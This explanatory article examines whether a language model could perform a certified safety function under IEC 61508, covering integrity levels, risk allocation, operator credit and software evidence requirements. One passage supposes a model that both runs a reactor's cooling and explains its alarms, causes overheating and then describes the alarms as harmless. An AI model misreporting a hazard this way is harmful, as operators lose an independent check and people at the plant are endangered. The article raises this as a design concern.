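# Could a Language Model Be Assigned a Certified Safety Function?

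## What is a safety function, and what does certifying one mean?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with active protections, in which a sensor detects a dangerous condition, a logic unit processes the signal, and a motor stops or a valve closes. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in 1998. Manufacturers develop safety equipment to this standard and independent companies certify it, so that factory and refinery owners have grounds for trusting people's lives to it. Whether a language model could ever perform a certified safety function depends a good deal on the engineering meaning of "safety function", which is narrower than everyday usage suggests.

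Only some protections count as functional safety. IEC (2004), in its basic guide to the standard, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though it may guard against the same hazard.

Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026) recounts that before the 1980s engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, whose behaviour they could follow and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was harder to inspect, that its faults could stay hidden for long periods until a particular condition triggered them, and that people could change it too easily. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to allow computers in safety systems despite these objections, under set conditions. The current edition dates from 2010,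 and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next one.

### A press and a pressure vessel

Engineers call the machine, plant or vehicle that can cause the harm the *equipment under control* (EUC). A *safety function* brings the EUC to a safe state, or keeps it there, to guard against one "specific hazardous event", according to the standard's definition quoted in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022). A *safe state* is a condition in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. "Keep the plant safe" is not a safety function, because it doesn't specify an event to prevent or a state to reach.

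On a press that stamps sheet metal, the hazardous event is the slide coming down on the operator's hand, and the safe state is the slide at rest. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams across the opening, stops the downstroke as soon as a hand interrupts a beam. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sets out the conditions for using one in *Presence Sensing Devices*. The curtain must be far enough from the die for the slide to stop before the hand reaches it. If something in the curtain fails, the normal stopping action must still work, and the press must not start another stroke until someone has corrected the failure. OSHA bars light curtains from presses with a full-revolution clutch. Once engaged, such a clutch carries the slide through its whole stroke, so even a perfect detector could not bring the machine to its safe state.

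A pressure trip does the same job for a vessel in a chemical plant. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) divides it into the three subsystems that make up most safety functions: an input element that measures the pressure, a logic solver (here a programmable safety controller) and a final element, the shutdown valve. When the pressure passes a set limit, the controller closes the valve. Lundteigen's sample requirements for this kind of trip specify a response time of 500 milliseconds. They also require the shutdown valves to de-energise if the controller loses power, so that this failure also leads to the safe state.

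The specification of a safety function states what the function must do and how reliably it must do it, with the required reliability given as a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, at SIL 2.

### How often it may fail

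There are four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level limits dangerous failures, in a unit that depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces IEC 61508's three modes. In low demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come at most once a year. In high demand mode, they come more often. In continuous mode, the function holds the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

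The pressure trip may sit idle for years, so the relevant measure is its average *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it won't work when the pressure rises. Hands may break the beams of a light curtain many times in a shift, so someone will soon reach through after a dangerous failure. The relevant measure there is how often such failures occur, the *dangerous failure frequency* per hour (PFH). High demand and continuous mode both use PFH.

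| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) | Risk reduction factor (1 ÷ PFD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Lundteigen gives an example from the SIL 2 row in which a function with a PFD of 0.005 may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If the pressure in the vessel climbs too high once a year, the trip reduces hazardous events from one a year to one every 200 years on average, which is a risk reduction factor of 200. For the light curtain, the same row allows one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours, or roughly every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. A company with a thousand such presses running round the clock should therefore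 expect between one and nine dangerous failures a year.

(The two columns agree at about one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a PFH of 10⁻⁶ comes to a little under 0.01 dangerous failures a year, and a PFD of 0.01 with one demand a year gives almost the same.)

According to IEC's guide, IEC 61508 does not apply to functions that need less than SIL 1. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4, the highest level, because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate systems that meet it, but that many railway signalling functions do meet it. A risk analysis of the particular plant determines which level a function needs.

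### Random and systematic failure

Lundteigen gives two reasons for using SILs rather than a number alone. PFD and PFH leave out some kinds of failure, and a number gives engineers no guidance on how to write software or organise their work. A SIL comes with requirements on both.

The numbers describe *random hardware failures* well, such as a valve sticking or a transistor burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large population of valves fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in calculations. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes systematic faults as inherent in the system since its design and attributes a large proportion of them to software.

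Software has only this second kind, because a program does not wear out. Suppose a programmer types a pressure limit of 30 bar where the specification has 20. In the vocabulary that Egawa and Mariani set out, the wrong constant is a *fault*, the controller's wrong result at 25 bar is an *error* (a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one), and the valve that stays open is the *failure*. Every controller with that program has the fault from the first day and will fail whenever the pressure settles between 20 and 30 bar. A second controller with the same program would not help, because both would fail together, which engineers call a *common cause failure*. The chip that runs the program can fail at random, but that is a hardware failure.

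Experts disagree about how far systematic failures can be quantified. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, states that engineers cannot quantify them because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. Lundteigen, however, writes that PFD and PFH cover such failures to a certain extent. Both have a point, because the faulty trip fails at a definite frequency in a given plant, as often as the pressure lands in the bad range, but that frequency depends on the plant's *operational profile*, the range of situations it meets and how often each occurs. In another plant, the identical program could fail ten times as often or never. IEC 61508 mostly avoids the problem by controlling how people develop the software, with more rigour at each higher level.

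### Levels for functions, capabilities for components

A SIL belongs to a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. In the rotating blade example from IEC's guide, the integrity of the function depends on the interlock switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake together. Strictly speaking, then, neither a controller nor a language model can be SIL 2 on its own, although sales brochures often describe controllers that way.

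A component can have a *systematic capability*, rated from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating is a measure of confidence that the component is free enough of systematic faults for use at the matching SIL, provided that the user follows the manufacturer's safety manual. Reeve's example is a temperature sensor with SC 2. Its "element safety function" is to measure from 0 to 100 °C with a stated accuracy and send the result as an electrical current, and the SC 2 rating covers only that function. Two independent components in parallel can together have a rating one grade higher than the weaker of them, but adding more components doesn't increase the gain beyond one grade.

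You can tell little about a safety function from a good grade on one of its components. Reeve also shows a specimen data sheet for a position sensor with SC 2 and a PFD of 0.0094. The PFDs of the sensor, logic and final element add up, and for SIL 2 the sum must stay below 0.01. This sensor would use 94 per cent of that allowance and leave 0.0006 for the controller and the valve. The hardware rules that Lundteigen reproduces are a constraint as well. They limit a single complex device with this sensor's mix of safe and dangerous failures to SIL 1, so a designer aiming for SIL 2 would have to install two.

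### What a certificate is

IEC writes the standard but does not certify anyone. Independent certification bodies do that, according to the foreword to the draft third edition of IEC's volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Lundteigen names two, exida and TÜV. TÜV is a group of separate companies, including TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Süd and TÜV Nord.

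exida's *Back to Basics 14 Systematic Capability* describes what assessors look at before a component gets its rating. They examine the design for mechanisms that control faults in operation, such as a diagnostic that detects incorrect execution of the software. They also examine the supplier's development process and management system, to judge whether its procedures keep design errors out in the first place. So the certificate covers the way a company works as well as the object it sells.

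A certificate also comes with conditions. Lundteigen describes a safety controller from the engineering company ABB whose TÜV Süd certificate doesn't cover use outside ABB's safety manual. Under the manual, customers can program the controller for functions up to SIL 3 in function block diagrams, a graphical language, or in structured text without loops. They can use sequential function charts only up to SIL 2. The programming tool blocks the download to the controller for some violations of the manual.

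A component's certificate covers only that component, not the finished safety function in a particular plant. The plant's owner, or an engineering firm acting for the owner, combines certified parts and calculates their total probability of failure. The design then undergoes a *functional safety assessment*, an independent review that IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, requires before start-up and at intervals during operation. A "certified safety function" usually means certified components in a design that has passed this review.

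A general quality seal for AI is different from certification of a safety function. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd*, for example, is a programme for demonstrating that autonomous and intelligent systems adhere to ethical criteria. Such a demonstration may be worth having, but a press operator needs to know whether the slide will stop, and the demonstration doesn't provide a failure rate for that.

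### Other scales

Several industries have their own grades.

| Scale | Field | Mildest to strictest | Relation to SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance level (PL) | Machinery | a, b, c, d, e | By failures per hour, b and c lie in the SIL 1 band, d in SIL 2, and e begins at SIL 3 |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Cars | A, B, C, D | No exact equivalent |
| Design assurance level (DAL) | Aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | No exact equivalent |

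None of these scales converts exactly into SIL. The machinery scale comes closest, but ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, warns that a performance level requires more than the right failure rate. It also depends on the control system's architecture, diagnostics and defences against common cause failure. The machinery standard does not cover low demand mode, so the pressure trip could not have a performance level. Car makers derive an ASIL from the severity of the harm, the exposure to it and the driver's chance of controlling the situation. Aircraft developers derive a design assurance level from the effect of a failure on the aircraft. People do mix up scales. Light curtains, for example, have their own scale, Types 1 to 4, and DGUV reports that in the past users equated Types 2, 3 and 4 with Categories 2, 3 and 4 for control systems,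 which came from a different standard.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It takes an input called a prompt and produces output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its behaviour comes from weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, so it has no line like the one with the 30-bar limit for a reviewer to find and correct. Myklebust and colleagues list this "indirect implementation of specification" among the typical challenges of trained models in general. A prompt can contain any text, whereas a pressure trip reads one number within a known range. The output is usually sampled, which means the software picks each token at random using probabilities the model computes, so the same prompt can give different answers. A wrong answer is still not a random failure in the engineers' sense, because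 its probability comes from training and is the same in every copy. An operator can turn sampling off, which makes the answers more repeatable but not more correct. Suppliers also replace their models often, sometimes several times a year, while a safety system stays in operation for ten to thirty years and sometimes longer, according to Lundteigen.

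## How is risk reduction shared out among the parts of a system?

How much these traits count against a language model depends on how much of a plant's safety would rest on it. Engineers decide this in a step called *allocation*. They work out how much the risk must be reduced and divide that reduction among independent safeguards, or *protection layers*. A SIL applies only to the share they assign to an electronic safety function.

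The process industries commonly use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. Lundteigen describes it as a table that specialists fill in together at a workshop. Each row starts with something that can go wrong and how often it happens, and the specialists multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails.

### The reactor

Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat and a control loop adjusts the flow of cooling water. If the loop fails dangerously, the reactor overheats and the pressure rises. The pressure itself should then push open a relief valve, venting the vessel. Allocating the risk reduction takes four steps.

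1. **Identify the hazardous event.** The vessel bursts from overpressure. The cause is a dangerous failure of the control loop, which happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
2. **Set a tolerable frequency.** The company will accept 2 bursts in 100,000 years, or 0.00002 a year.
3. **Credit the existing layers.** The relief valve has a PFD of 0.01, so the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year.
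4. **Assign the gap.** That is 50 times too often. A new safety function has to supply a risk reduction factor of 50, which means a PFD of 0.02, and this lies in the SIL 1 band.

The new function could be a trip that shuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high. Its 0.02 has to cover the sensor, the logic and the valve together.

The relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 100 and the trip by a factor of 50, but the valve has no SIL because the functional safety standards don't address purely mechanical equipment. Without the valve, the trip would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000 by itself, which is a PFD of 0.0002, or SIL 3. The SIL required of the trip therefore depends on the other layers as much as on the hazard, and a designer can lower the SIL required of a model by adding a valve.

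Real tables have more than one row. If a cooling pump also failed once in ten years with the same result, the two rows would add up to 0.002 a year, and the trip would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. That factor is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, where Lundteigen takes the stricter level, SIL 2.

Setting the tolerable frequency means deciding how much harm to accept, and practice varies. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single hazardous event that could lead to such a loss, the limit is typically once in 100,000 years. The reactor's figure is between the two. Some countries set numerical limits by law, while the United States leaves the choice to the operating companies. Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable",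 a company whose risk falls in the middle range also has to keep adding measures until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Why the layers have to be independent

The layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if each layer fails independently of the others and of whatever made the pressure rise. Suppose a sticky product has clogged both the relief valve and the pipe to the trip's pressure sensor on one in every 1,000 occasions when the pressure rises. The probability that both layers fail independently is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Clogging adds another 0.001, so the vessel would burst about 12 times in 100,000 years, six times the tolerable frequency.

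The first edition of IEC 61511 (2003) gives almost this case, a process fluid that plugs both relief valves and sensors, as something to look for. It requires an assessment of how independent, diverse and physically separate the layers are, and of the common causes that could defeat several at once. A common way to fail this assessment is for a trip to share a sensor with the control loop. If the loop lets the reactor overheat because the sensor reads low, the trip gets the same low reading.

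A spare controller may not help either. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, goes through the current text in a podcast. A note in the standard rules out counting a hot backup controller as independent of the primary one, because the two share firmware, diagnostics and a switching mechanism. The backup takes over only if something detects that the primary has failed.

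### Two limits on ordinary control systems

The reactor's figure of 0.1 failures a year comes from IEC 61511, which sets two limits for the basic process control system, the ordinary system that keeps a plant running and has not been developed to a safety standard.

One limit applies when engineers want to count such a system as a protection layer. They may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for it, which is a PFD of 0.1. The 2003 text put the limit just below 10 and required anyone claiming more than 10 to design the system to the standard. The current wording, "less than or equal to 10", dates from the 2016 edition. (The set of volumes that IEC (2026) sells as IEC 61511:2026 contains that edition with a 2017 amendment, not a new one.)

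The other limit applies when the control system itself causes the problem. Nobody may assume a dangerous failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), or about one in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year.

Both limits are at the point where SIL 1 begins. Marszal explains in another episode for Kenexis that anyone who assumes a lower failure rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 control loop, and then has to design, operate and test it as one. HSE, the British safety regulator, likewise treats a control system as safety related if the argument that a risk is tolerable depends on that system failing less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour.

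Engineers complain about the second limit in nearly every analysis, and Marszal concedes that the complaint has some merit. The limit implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous loop failures a year, but most plants have fewer. The industry accepts the figure partly because people change ordinary loops without formal review or switch them to manual.

A further rule limits how many layers that run through the same control system engineers may credit in a single row of the analysis. They may credit two, or only one if the control system itself caused the event. Marszal's fault tree calculations support this limit. Two layers that share only the processor can reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100, but adding more layers on the same processor won't raise it to 1,000.

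Both limits cover any ordinary control system not developed to the standard, so they should also cover a language model that runs the controls. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence in the petroleum sector* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the classification society DNV for Norway's offshore regulator, is more cautious and states that the failure-rate limit may also be relevant to functions based on AI. An engineer may assume a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, and equipment does not automatically meet that rate. Even the factor of 10 requires a design that can achieve it, documentation and regular tests. A model at the controls could easily fail more often than once in ten years, and the reactor's other layers would then have to provide the additional risk reduction.

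### The operator who answers the alarm

People are protection layers too. Say the reactor has a high-temperature alarm with its own sensor, and an operator who hears it opens an emergency cooling valve. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 0.01 may be achievable. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend a stricter limit, a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for any barrier that a human has to activate.

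Even the factor of 10 greatly changes what the reactor's trip has to do. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, which is only five times too often. The trip would then need a PFD of 0.2. That is below SIL 1, so IEC 61508 would no longer apply to it. Whether the reactor needs a SIL-rated trip at all therefore depends on whether the operator can be credited with that factor of 10.

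According to a presentation by the regulator's laboratory (HSL, 2016), HSE would refuse this credit if the operator relies on the control system's sensor, uses a valve that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. If the claimed risk reduction is greater than a factor of 10, the alarm and the operator together become a safety function at SIL 1 or SIL 2. Under the guidance that HSE cites for such alarms, the operator must have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant" and be trained in it.

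Under British guidance, a model that takes over from the operator does not receive the operator's risk reduction credit. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries* defines an alarm function as one that includes an operator response, and adds "(not automated)". A model that opens the cooling valve itself is therefore an automatic function, and the plant has to justify its PFD from scratch. The model might still be credited with a factor of 10 as a layer in the ordinary control system, but only on evidence about the model itself.

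One could reasonably argue that this is unfair to the model, because the standard it has to meet is a person who fails one time in ten. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project, mentions that AI engineers may talk of 94 per cent correct answers. That would be 0.06 failures per question, better than the operator's 0.1. Bye compares this with nuclear process control, where the required failure rates are around 10⁻⁶, but the requirement for the reactor's alarm is far less strict.

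Answering 94 per cent of a set of questions correctly does not show that a model would respond correctly on 94 per cent of the occasions when this reactor overheats. The conditions on alarms weaken the argument further, because if the right response is simple, obvious and never varies, a conventional controller can carry it out, and engineers already know how to certify one. A language model would be most useful when forty alarms sound at once and nobody can tell what is wrong, which is also when an operator has the weakest claim to credit for reducing risk.

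A model that only advises is a harder case. The operator still acts, so the response isn't automated, but HSE also requires any supporting hardware or software to have the integrity that the claim needs. If the operator can't respond correctly without the model, the model is part of the function. If the alarm, the written procedure and the valve all work without it, the operator's credit can stand, provided that the advice doesn't make the operator perform worse. An operator who would have opened the valve on hearing the alarm may hold back because the model gives a fluent explanation attributing the alarm to a faulty sensor. Bye raises the same concern, that operators may keep trusting a model when it fails or ignore it when it is right.

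The risk is greater if one model both runs the cooling and explains the alarms, because a single misunderstanding could lead it to cause overheating and then explain the resulting alarms as harmless. Markussen and colleagues stress that a human can serve as a barrier only if there is a way to detect the unsafe condition independently of the system that contains the AI. A model may not raise an alarm in a situation that its training didn't cover.

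### How car makers split a requirement

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, has a formal procedure for dividing one safety requirement between two elements, called *ASIL decomposition*. Besides the grades A to D, it uses the label QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary good engineering is enough and no safety-specific measures apply. The standard permits these splits:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
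|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

The table is easy to remember if QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, because the grades of the two parts then always add up to the original grade. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, so a B element from a split D requirement is labelled "B(D)".

The split is allowed only if each element can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. The developers must show this independence by analysing the failures that could affect both. The split relaxes only the measures against systematic faults, and the numerical targets for random hardware failures stay at the original grade.

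Suppose a car's steering assistant has an ASIL D requirement never to turn the wheel with more than a certain force. A complicated program works out how much to steer, and a small limiter caps the force at that limit. If the limiter meets ASIL D, the program can be QM. When a requirement is split between a main function and a guarding mechanism, ISO 26262 recommends giving the higher grade to the guarding mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler.

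The QM element of a D + QM split is the most attractive place in any of the standards to put a language model, since it needs no safety evidence of its own. But this split doesn't really share out the risk reduction, because the limiter carries the whole requirement. More equal splits do share it, but in a B + B split, for example, a model would have to meet the requirements of ASIL B.

The process industry has a looser version of the same idea. A note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 lets engineers meet a SIL 3 requirement by combining two lower-rated systems, for example one at SIL 2 and one at SIL 1, but both must be rated.

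### What a model could be doing

There are four broad roles for a model around a hazardous machine. (ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, grades them more finely.)

| Role | At the reactor | Is the model part of a function with a SIL? |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the safety function | Deciding when to shut off the feed | Yes, SIL 1 |
| Controlling the equipment | Setting the flow of cooling water | No, if independent layers cover its failures and nobody claims fewer than 10⁻⁵ per hour |
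| Advising a human | Explaining the temperature alarm | Only if the operator's response depends on it and the plant claims a factor above 10 |
| Helping to develop or maintain the safety system | Drafting the trip's logic or its test schedule | No, but its mistakes can end up inside one |

Markussen and colleagues expect the oil industry to start at the bottom of this table, with AI that writes documents and code, and to move on to advice and later to control. They don't expect AI in dedicated safety functions in the near future. Such functions carry a heavy burden of proof, and their logic is usually so simple that the extra complexity of AI would be hard to justify. They can imagine one exception in the longer term, where AI is added as a second way to activate a safety function that only a human can activate today.

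The control role is the one where people disagree about what safety requires. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* that an AI can control a dangerous system without itself having to be safe. The reactor example supports their argument, as far as it goes. The trip reacts to the pressure regardless of why it rose, so the safety claim can rest on the trip and the relief valve. Bye accepts this reasoning for systems that engineers have confined, but concludes that AI should not enter the control loop of a nuclear plant without human oversight.

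The argument works for the reactor because a few measurements are enough to describe the dangerous condition and because shutting down is safe. Markussen and colleagues give counterexamples from offshore drilling rigs, where a dynamic positioning system holds the rig in place with its thrusters and a ballasting system keeps it level. Stopping the whole process isn't a safe state for either system, so the rig needs a second, independent control function that can take over, and sometimes a human has to notice the problem and make the switch. Where even these measures can't reduce the risk enough, as with many functions in aircraft and cars, the control function is itself a continuous safety function and has to meet a high integrity level. A language model performing such a function would need a SIL or its equivalent, even though its only job is control.

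A model that plays no part in running the plant can also reduce its safety margin. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may treat an AI's analysis of equipment data as a reason to test safety equipment less often. For a simple trip with little self-diagnosis, the PFD is roughly proportional to the time between tests, because a stuck valve stays stuck until a test reveals it. If a model's maintenance plan doubles the time between tests at the reactor, the trip's PFD rises from 0.02 to about 0.04, and the expected number of vessel bursts in 100,000 years rises from 2 to about 4.

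## What evidence does each integrity level require?

After a risk analysis assigns a safety function a SIL, its developers must convince an assessor that the function reaches that level. The reactor's trip needed SIL 1 with the relief valve in place and SIL 3 without it. At SIL 3, the trip may need more devices, its developers must specify and test the software more strictly, and the assessor must be more independent of them.

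Much of the evidence is the same at every level. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, requires a written specification, code reviews, a test plan and control over every change even at SIL 1. The main difference between levels is the choice of techniques, which IEC 61508 grades separately for each level. Lundteigen explains what the grades require. A few techniques are mandatory. Developers who leave out a *highly recommended* technique have to explain why, but they can replace a *recommended* one with something similar without giving reasons. They also have to justify using a technique that is *not recommended*, which is the grade the software tables give to one use of artificial intelligence. The tables therefore leave developers some choice, provided that the assessor accepts their explanations.

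### From SIL 1 to SIL 4

The hardware rows below come from limits that Lundteigen reproduces, and the software and assessor rows from the 61508 Association's guide.

| Evidence | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe failure fraction, one complex device | 60% | 90% | 99% | One device is not enough |
| Safe failure fraction, two devices in parallel | No minimum | 60% | 90% | 99% |
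| Form of the software requirements | Structured natural language | Structured natural language | Semi-formal notation | Formal (mathematical) notation |
| Code that the tests must exercise | Every entry point | Also every statement | Also every branch | Also every condition (MC/DC) |
| Rigour of the techniques | R1 | R1 | R2 where available | Highest available |
| Minimum independence of the assessor | Another person | Another person or department | Another department or organisation | Another organisation |

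The hardware rows limit how far a designer can rely on one device. *Hardware fault tolerance* is the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can have and still work, so it is 0 for a single controller and 1 for a pair in which either can trip the reactor. The *safe failure fraction* is the share of a device's failures that lead to the safe state or that its own diagnostics detect in time. Suppose that, of every 100 controller failures, 50 close the valve, self-tests catch 42 in time, and 8 are dangerous and stay hidden. The fraction is 92 per cent, so SIL 2 needs one controller and SIL 3 needs two.

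These limits apply to devices whose failure modes nobody can list completely, which usually includes anything with a processor. Lundteigen describes them as "brake pads" on the PFD calculation, because an engineer could otherwise justify too simple a design by assuming optimistic failure rates. A manufacturer with extensive data on failures in service can use a simpler rule, which allows a single device up to SIL 2 in low demand mode and requires two for SIL 3 and three for SIL 4.

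A processor that runs a language model could probably meet the hardware limits, at added cost. For example, a regular checksum over the stored weights would detect a corrupted bit. But fault tolerance here covers only hardware, so adding a second processor with the same weights would raise it to 1 without preventing the model's wrong decisions.

The row on requirements is about how ambiguous they can be. At SIL 1, a sentence such as "the software shall close the feed valve when the pressure exceeds 20 bar" may be enough. A semi-formal version could be a state diagram whose symbols have fixed meanings. A formal version uses mathematical notation, so engineers can prove, for example, that no sequence of inputs leaves the valve open above 20 bar. IEC (2024) has issued a separate specification on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software.

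*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program the tests have run. Suppose the trip should close the valve if the pressure or the temperature is too high, but a programmer types "and" instead of "or". A test with both too high runs every statement, and the valve closes as it should. A test with both normal takes the other branch, and the valve correctly stays open. These two tests achieve the coverage for SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3 without revealing the mistake. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. When they test high pressure with a normal temperature, the valve stays open, which reveals the mistake.

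Testing every combination would also find it, but the number of combinations doubles with each condition. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, MC/DC ideally takes only one more test than there are conditions, so ten conditions would need 11 tests instead of 1,024. Parasoft, another tool vendor, says each kind of coverage is highly recommended at the level shown in the table and above, and recommended below it.

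R1, R2 and R3 grade how objectively a technique shows what it is meant to show. R1 covers techniques with few or no objective criteria for success, such as field trials or tests that an engineer chooses by judgement. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a coverage figure. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. IEC (2010) labels the annex containing this scale "informative", meaning it is guidance, but the 61508 Association instructs assessors in its guide to apply the scale as a minimum. The first two columns are encouraging for a language model because trials of the whole system count as R1.

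How independent the assessor must be depends on the project as well as the level. Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is more appropriate for projects with novel technology, greater complexity or a lack of experience with similar designs. A language model would involve all three, so it would need an assessor from another department at SIL 2 and from another organisation at SIL 3. That organisation can belong to the same company if its management and resources are separate. The guide covers SIL 4 only in part.

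### Three routes to a systematic capability

Software that performs part of a safety function needs a systematic capability that matches the function's SIL. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades software techniques by SIL, but the next edition will use systematic capability, according to *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between SIL and systematic capability among the changes to the hardware volume, on which voting closed on 13 November.

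Software can qualify for the rating by three routes. Route 1 is to develop it to IEC 61508 from the start, as a company normally would with a safety controller. A laboratory cannot take this route for a model it has already trained by other procedures.

Route 2, *proven in use*, relies on the software's record in service. Under The 61508 Association's guide, the supplier needs auditable figures for the number of copies in service and a database of reported faults, with an allowance for faults that users never reported. The supplier must then compare the resulting failure probability with the limits for the SIL. Blocks of untraceable licences don't count, because nobody knows whether anyone used them. The new function must also have an operational profile similar to the one under which the record was collected. IEC (2016), a specification on reusing software, provides for such claims only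 at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

A popular language model could accumulate operating hours quickly. For hardware, Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which a thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate. A hundred thousand copies of a model in constant use would need less than two weeks. But hours spent drafting emails do not resemble hours spent monitoring a reactor, and a user who gets a wrong answer may just ask again without reporting it. A new version also interrupts the record, unless the supplier has quantitative grounds for counting several versions as one. Even if the record contained no failures, the supplier would have to show statistically that it was long enough.

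Route 3 is an assessment of software that its supplier did not build to the standard and that lacks the hours that Route 2 requires. The developers write a full specification for the new use, with the same rigour as for any other safety software, and then review and test all of the code against it. They also identify every credible way the software could fail and provide a defence against each.

This is the most natural route for an existing language model, but its condition on unwanted functions suits such a model badly. If the software can do things that the safety function doesn't need, the developers must show that these cannot interfere with it. They can remove the extra functions, disable them, separate them from the rest or test extensively for interference. Developers can sometimes remove a function from an ordinary program by deleting a module. But a general-purpose model can translate,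 write poetry and discuss history with the same weights it would use to judge the reactor, so extensive testing is the only one of the four options readily available.

Suppliers can combine the routes, for example by using Route 2 for an old release, Route 3 for the changes made since, and Route 1 for everything they write from then on.

### Could a language model supply the evidence?

IEC 61508 has more than 200 software requirements, which serve 16 "desirable safety properties". Analog Devices lists these properties, which include completeness, correctness, predictability and the ability to be safely modified. Developers follow the prescribed process, which is supposed to produce the properties, rather than building in each one separately.

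For a model that reads the reactor's measurements and the operators' written log and decides whether to shut off the feed, some of the required evidence is unobtainable in principle, because no known method produces it for billions of trained weights. Some is obtainable but expensive, and some is available only from the company that trained the model, which already has it or could produce it.

A *complete requirements specification* is possible for simple tasks. "Shut off the feed within 500 milliseconds when the pressure exceeds 20 bar" is complete for any system, but a conventional controller can do that job. A language model would be used to catch trouble that nobody can describe in advance, as when an operator has logged an odd smell, two sensors disagree and someone has just replaced a valve. No specification can be complete for such cases. The obstacle is fundamental, but it comes from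 the task as much as from the model, since an experienced operator couldn't write down the whole rule either. Developers could still specify part of the behaviour, for example by listing conditions in which the model must always trip.

*Traceability* means that an assessor can follow each numbered requirement forward to its code and tests, and follow any piece of code back to a requirement. Developers could link a requirement to tests of the model, and even to training examples they wrote for it, but not to particular weights. Training adjusts the weights together, so no group of them corresponds to any one requirement, and most get their values from text unrelated to reactors. Putting the numbered requirements in the prompt doesn't solve this, because the weights still determine whether the model follows the prompt. This too is an obstacle of principle, at least with present methods.

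The same is true of *understandable modular design*. The 61508 Association's guide calls for simple modules with few connections between them, and for a safety-related part that is as small as practicable. A neural network's layers don't correspond to jobs like checking the pressure or reading the log. The guide also treats all of a program as safety related unless the developers can show that its safety functions are independent of the rest. For the reactor model, that means every weight, including those it uses for unrelated tasks.

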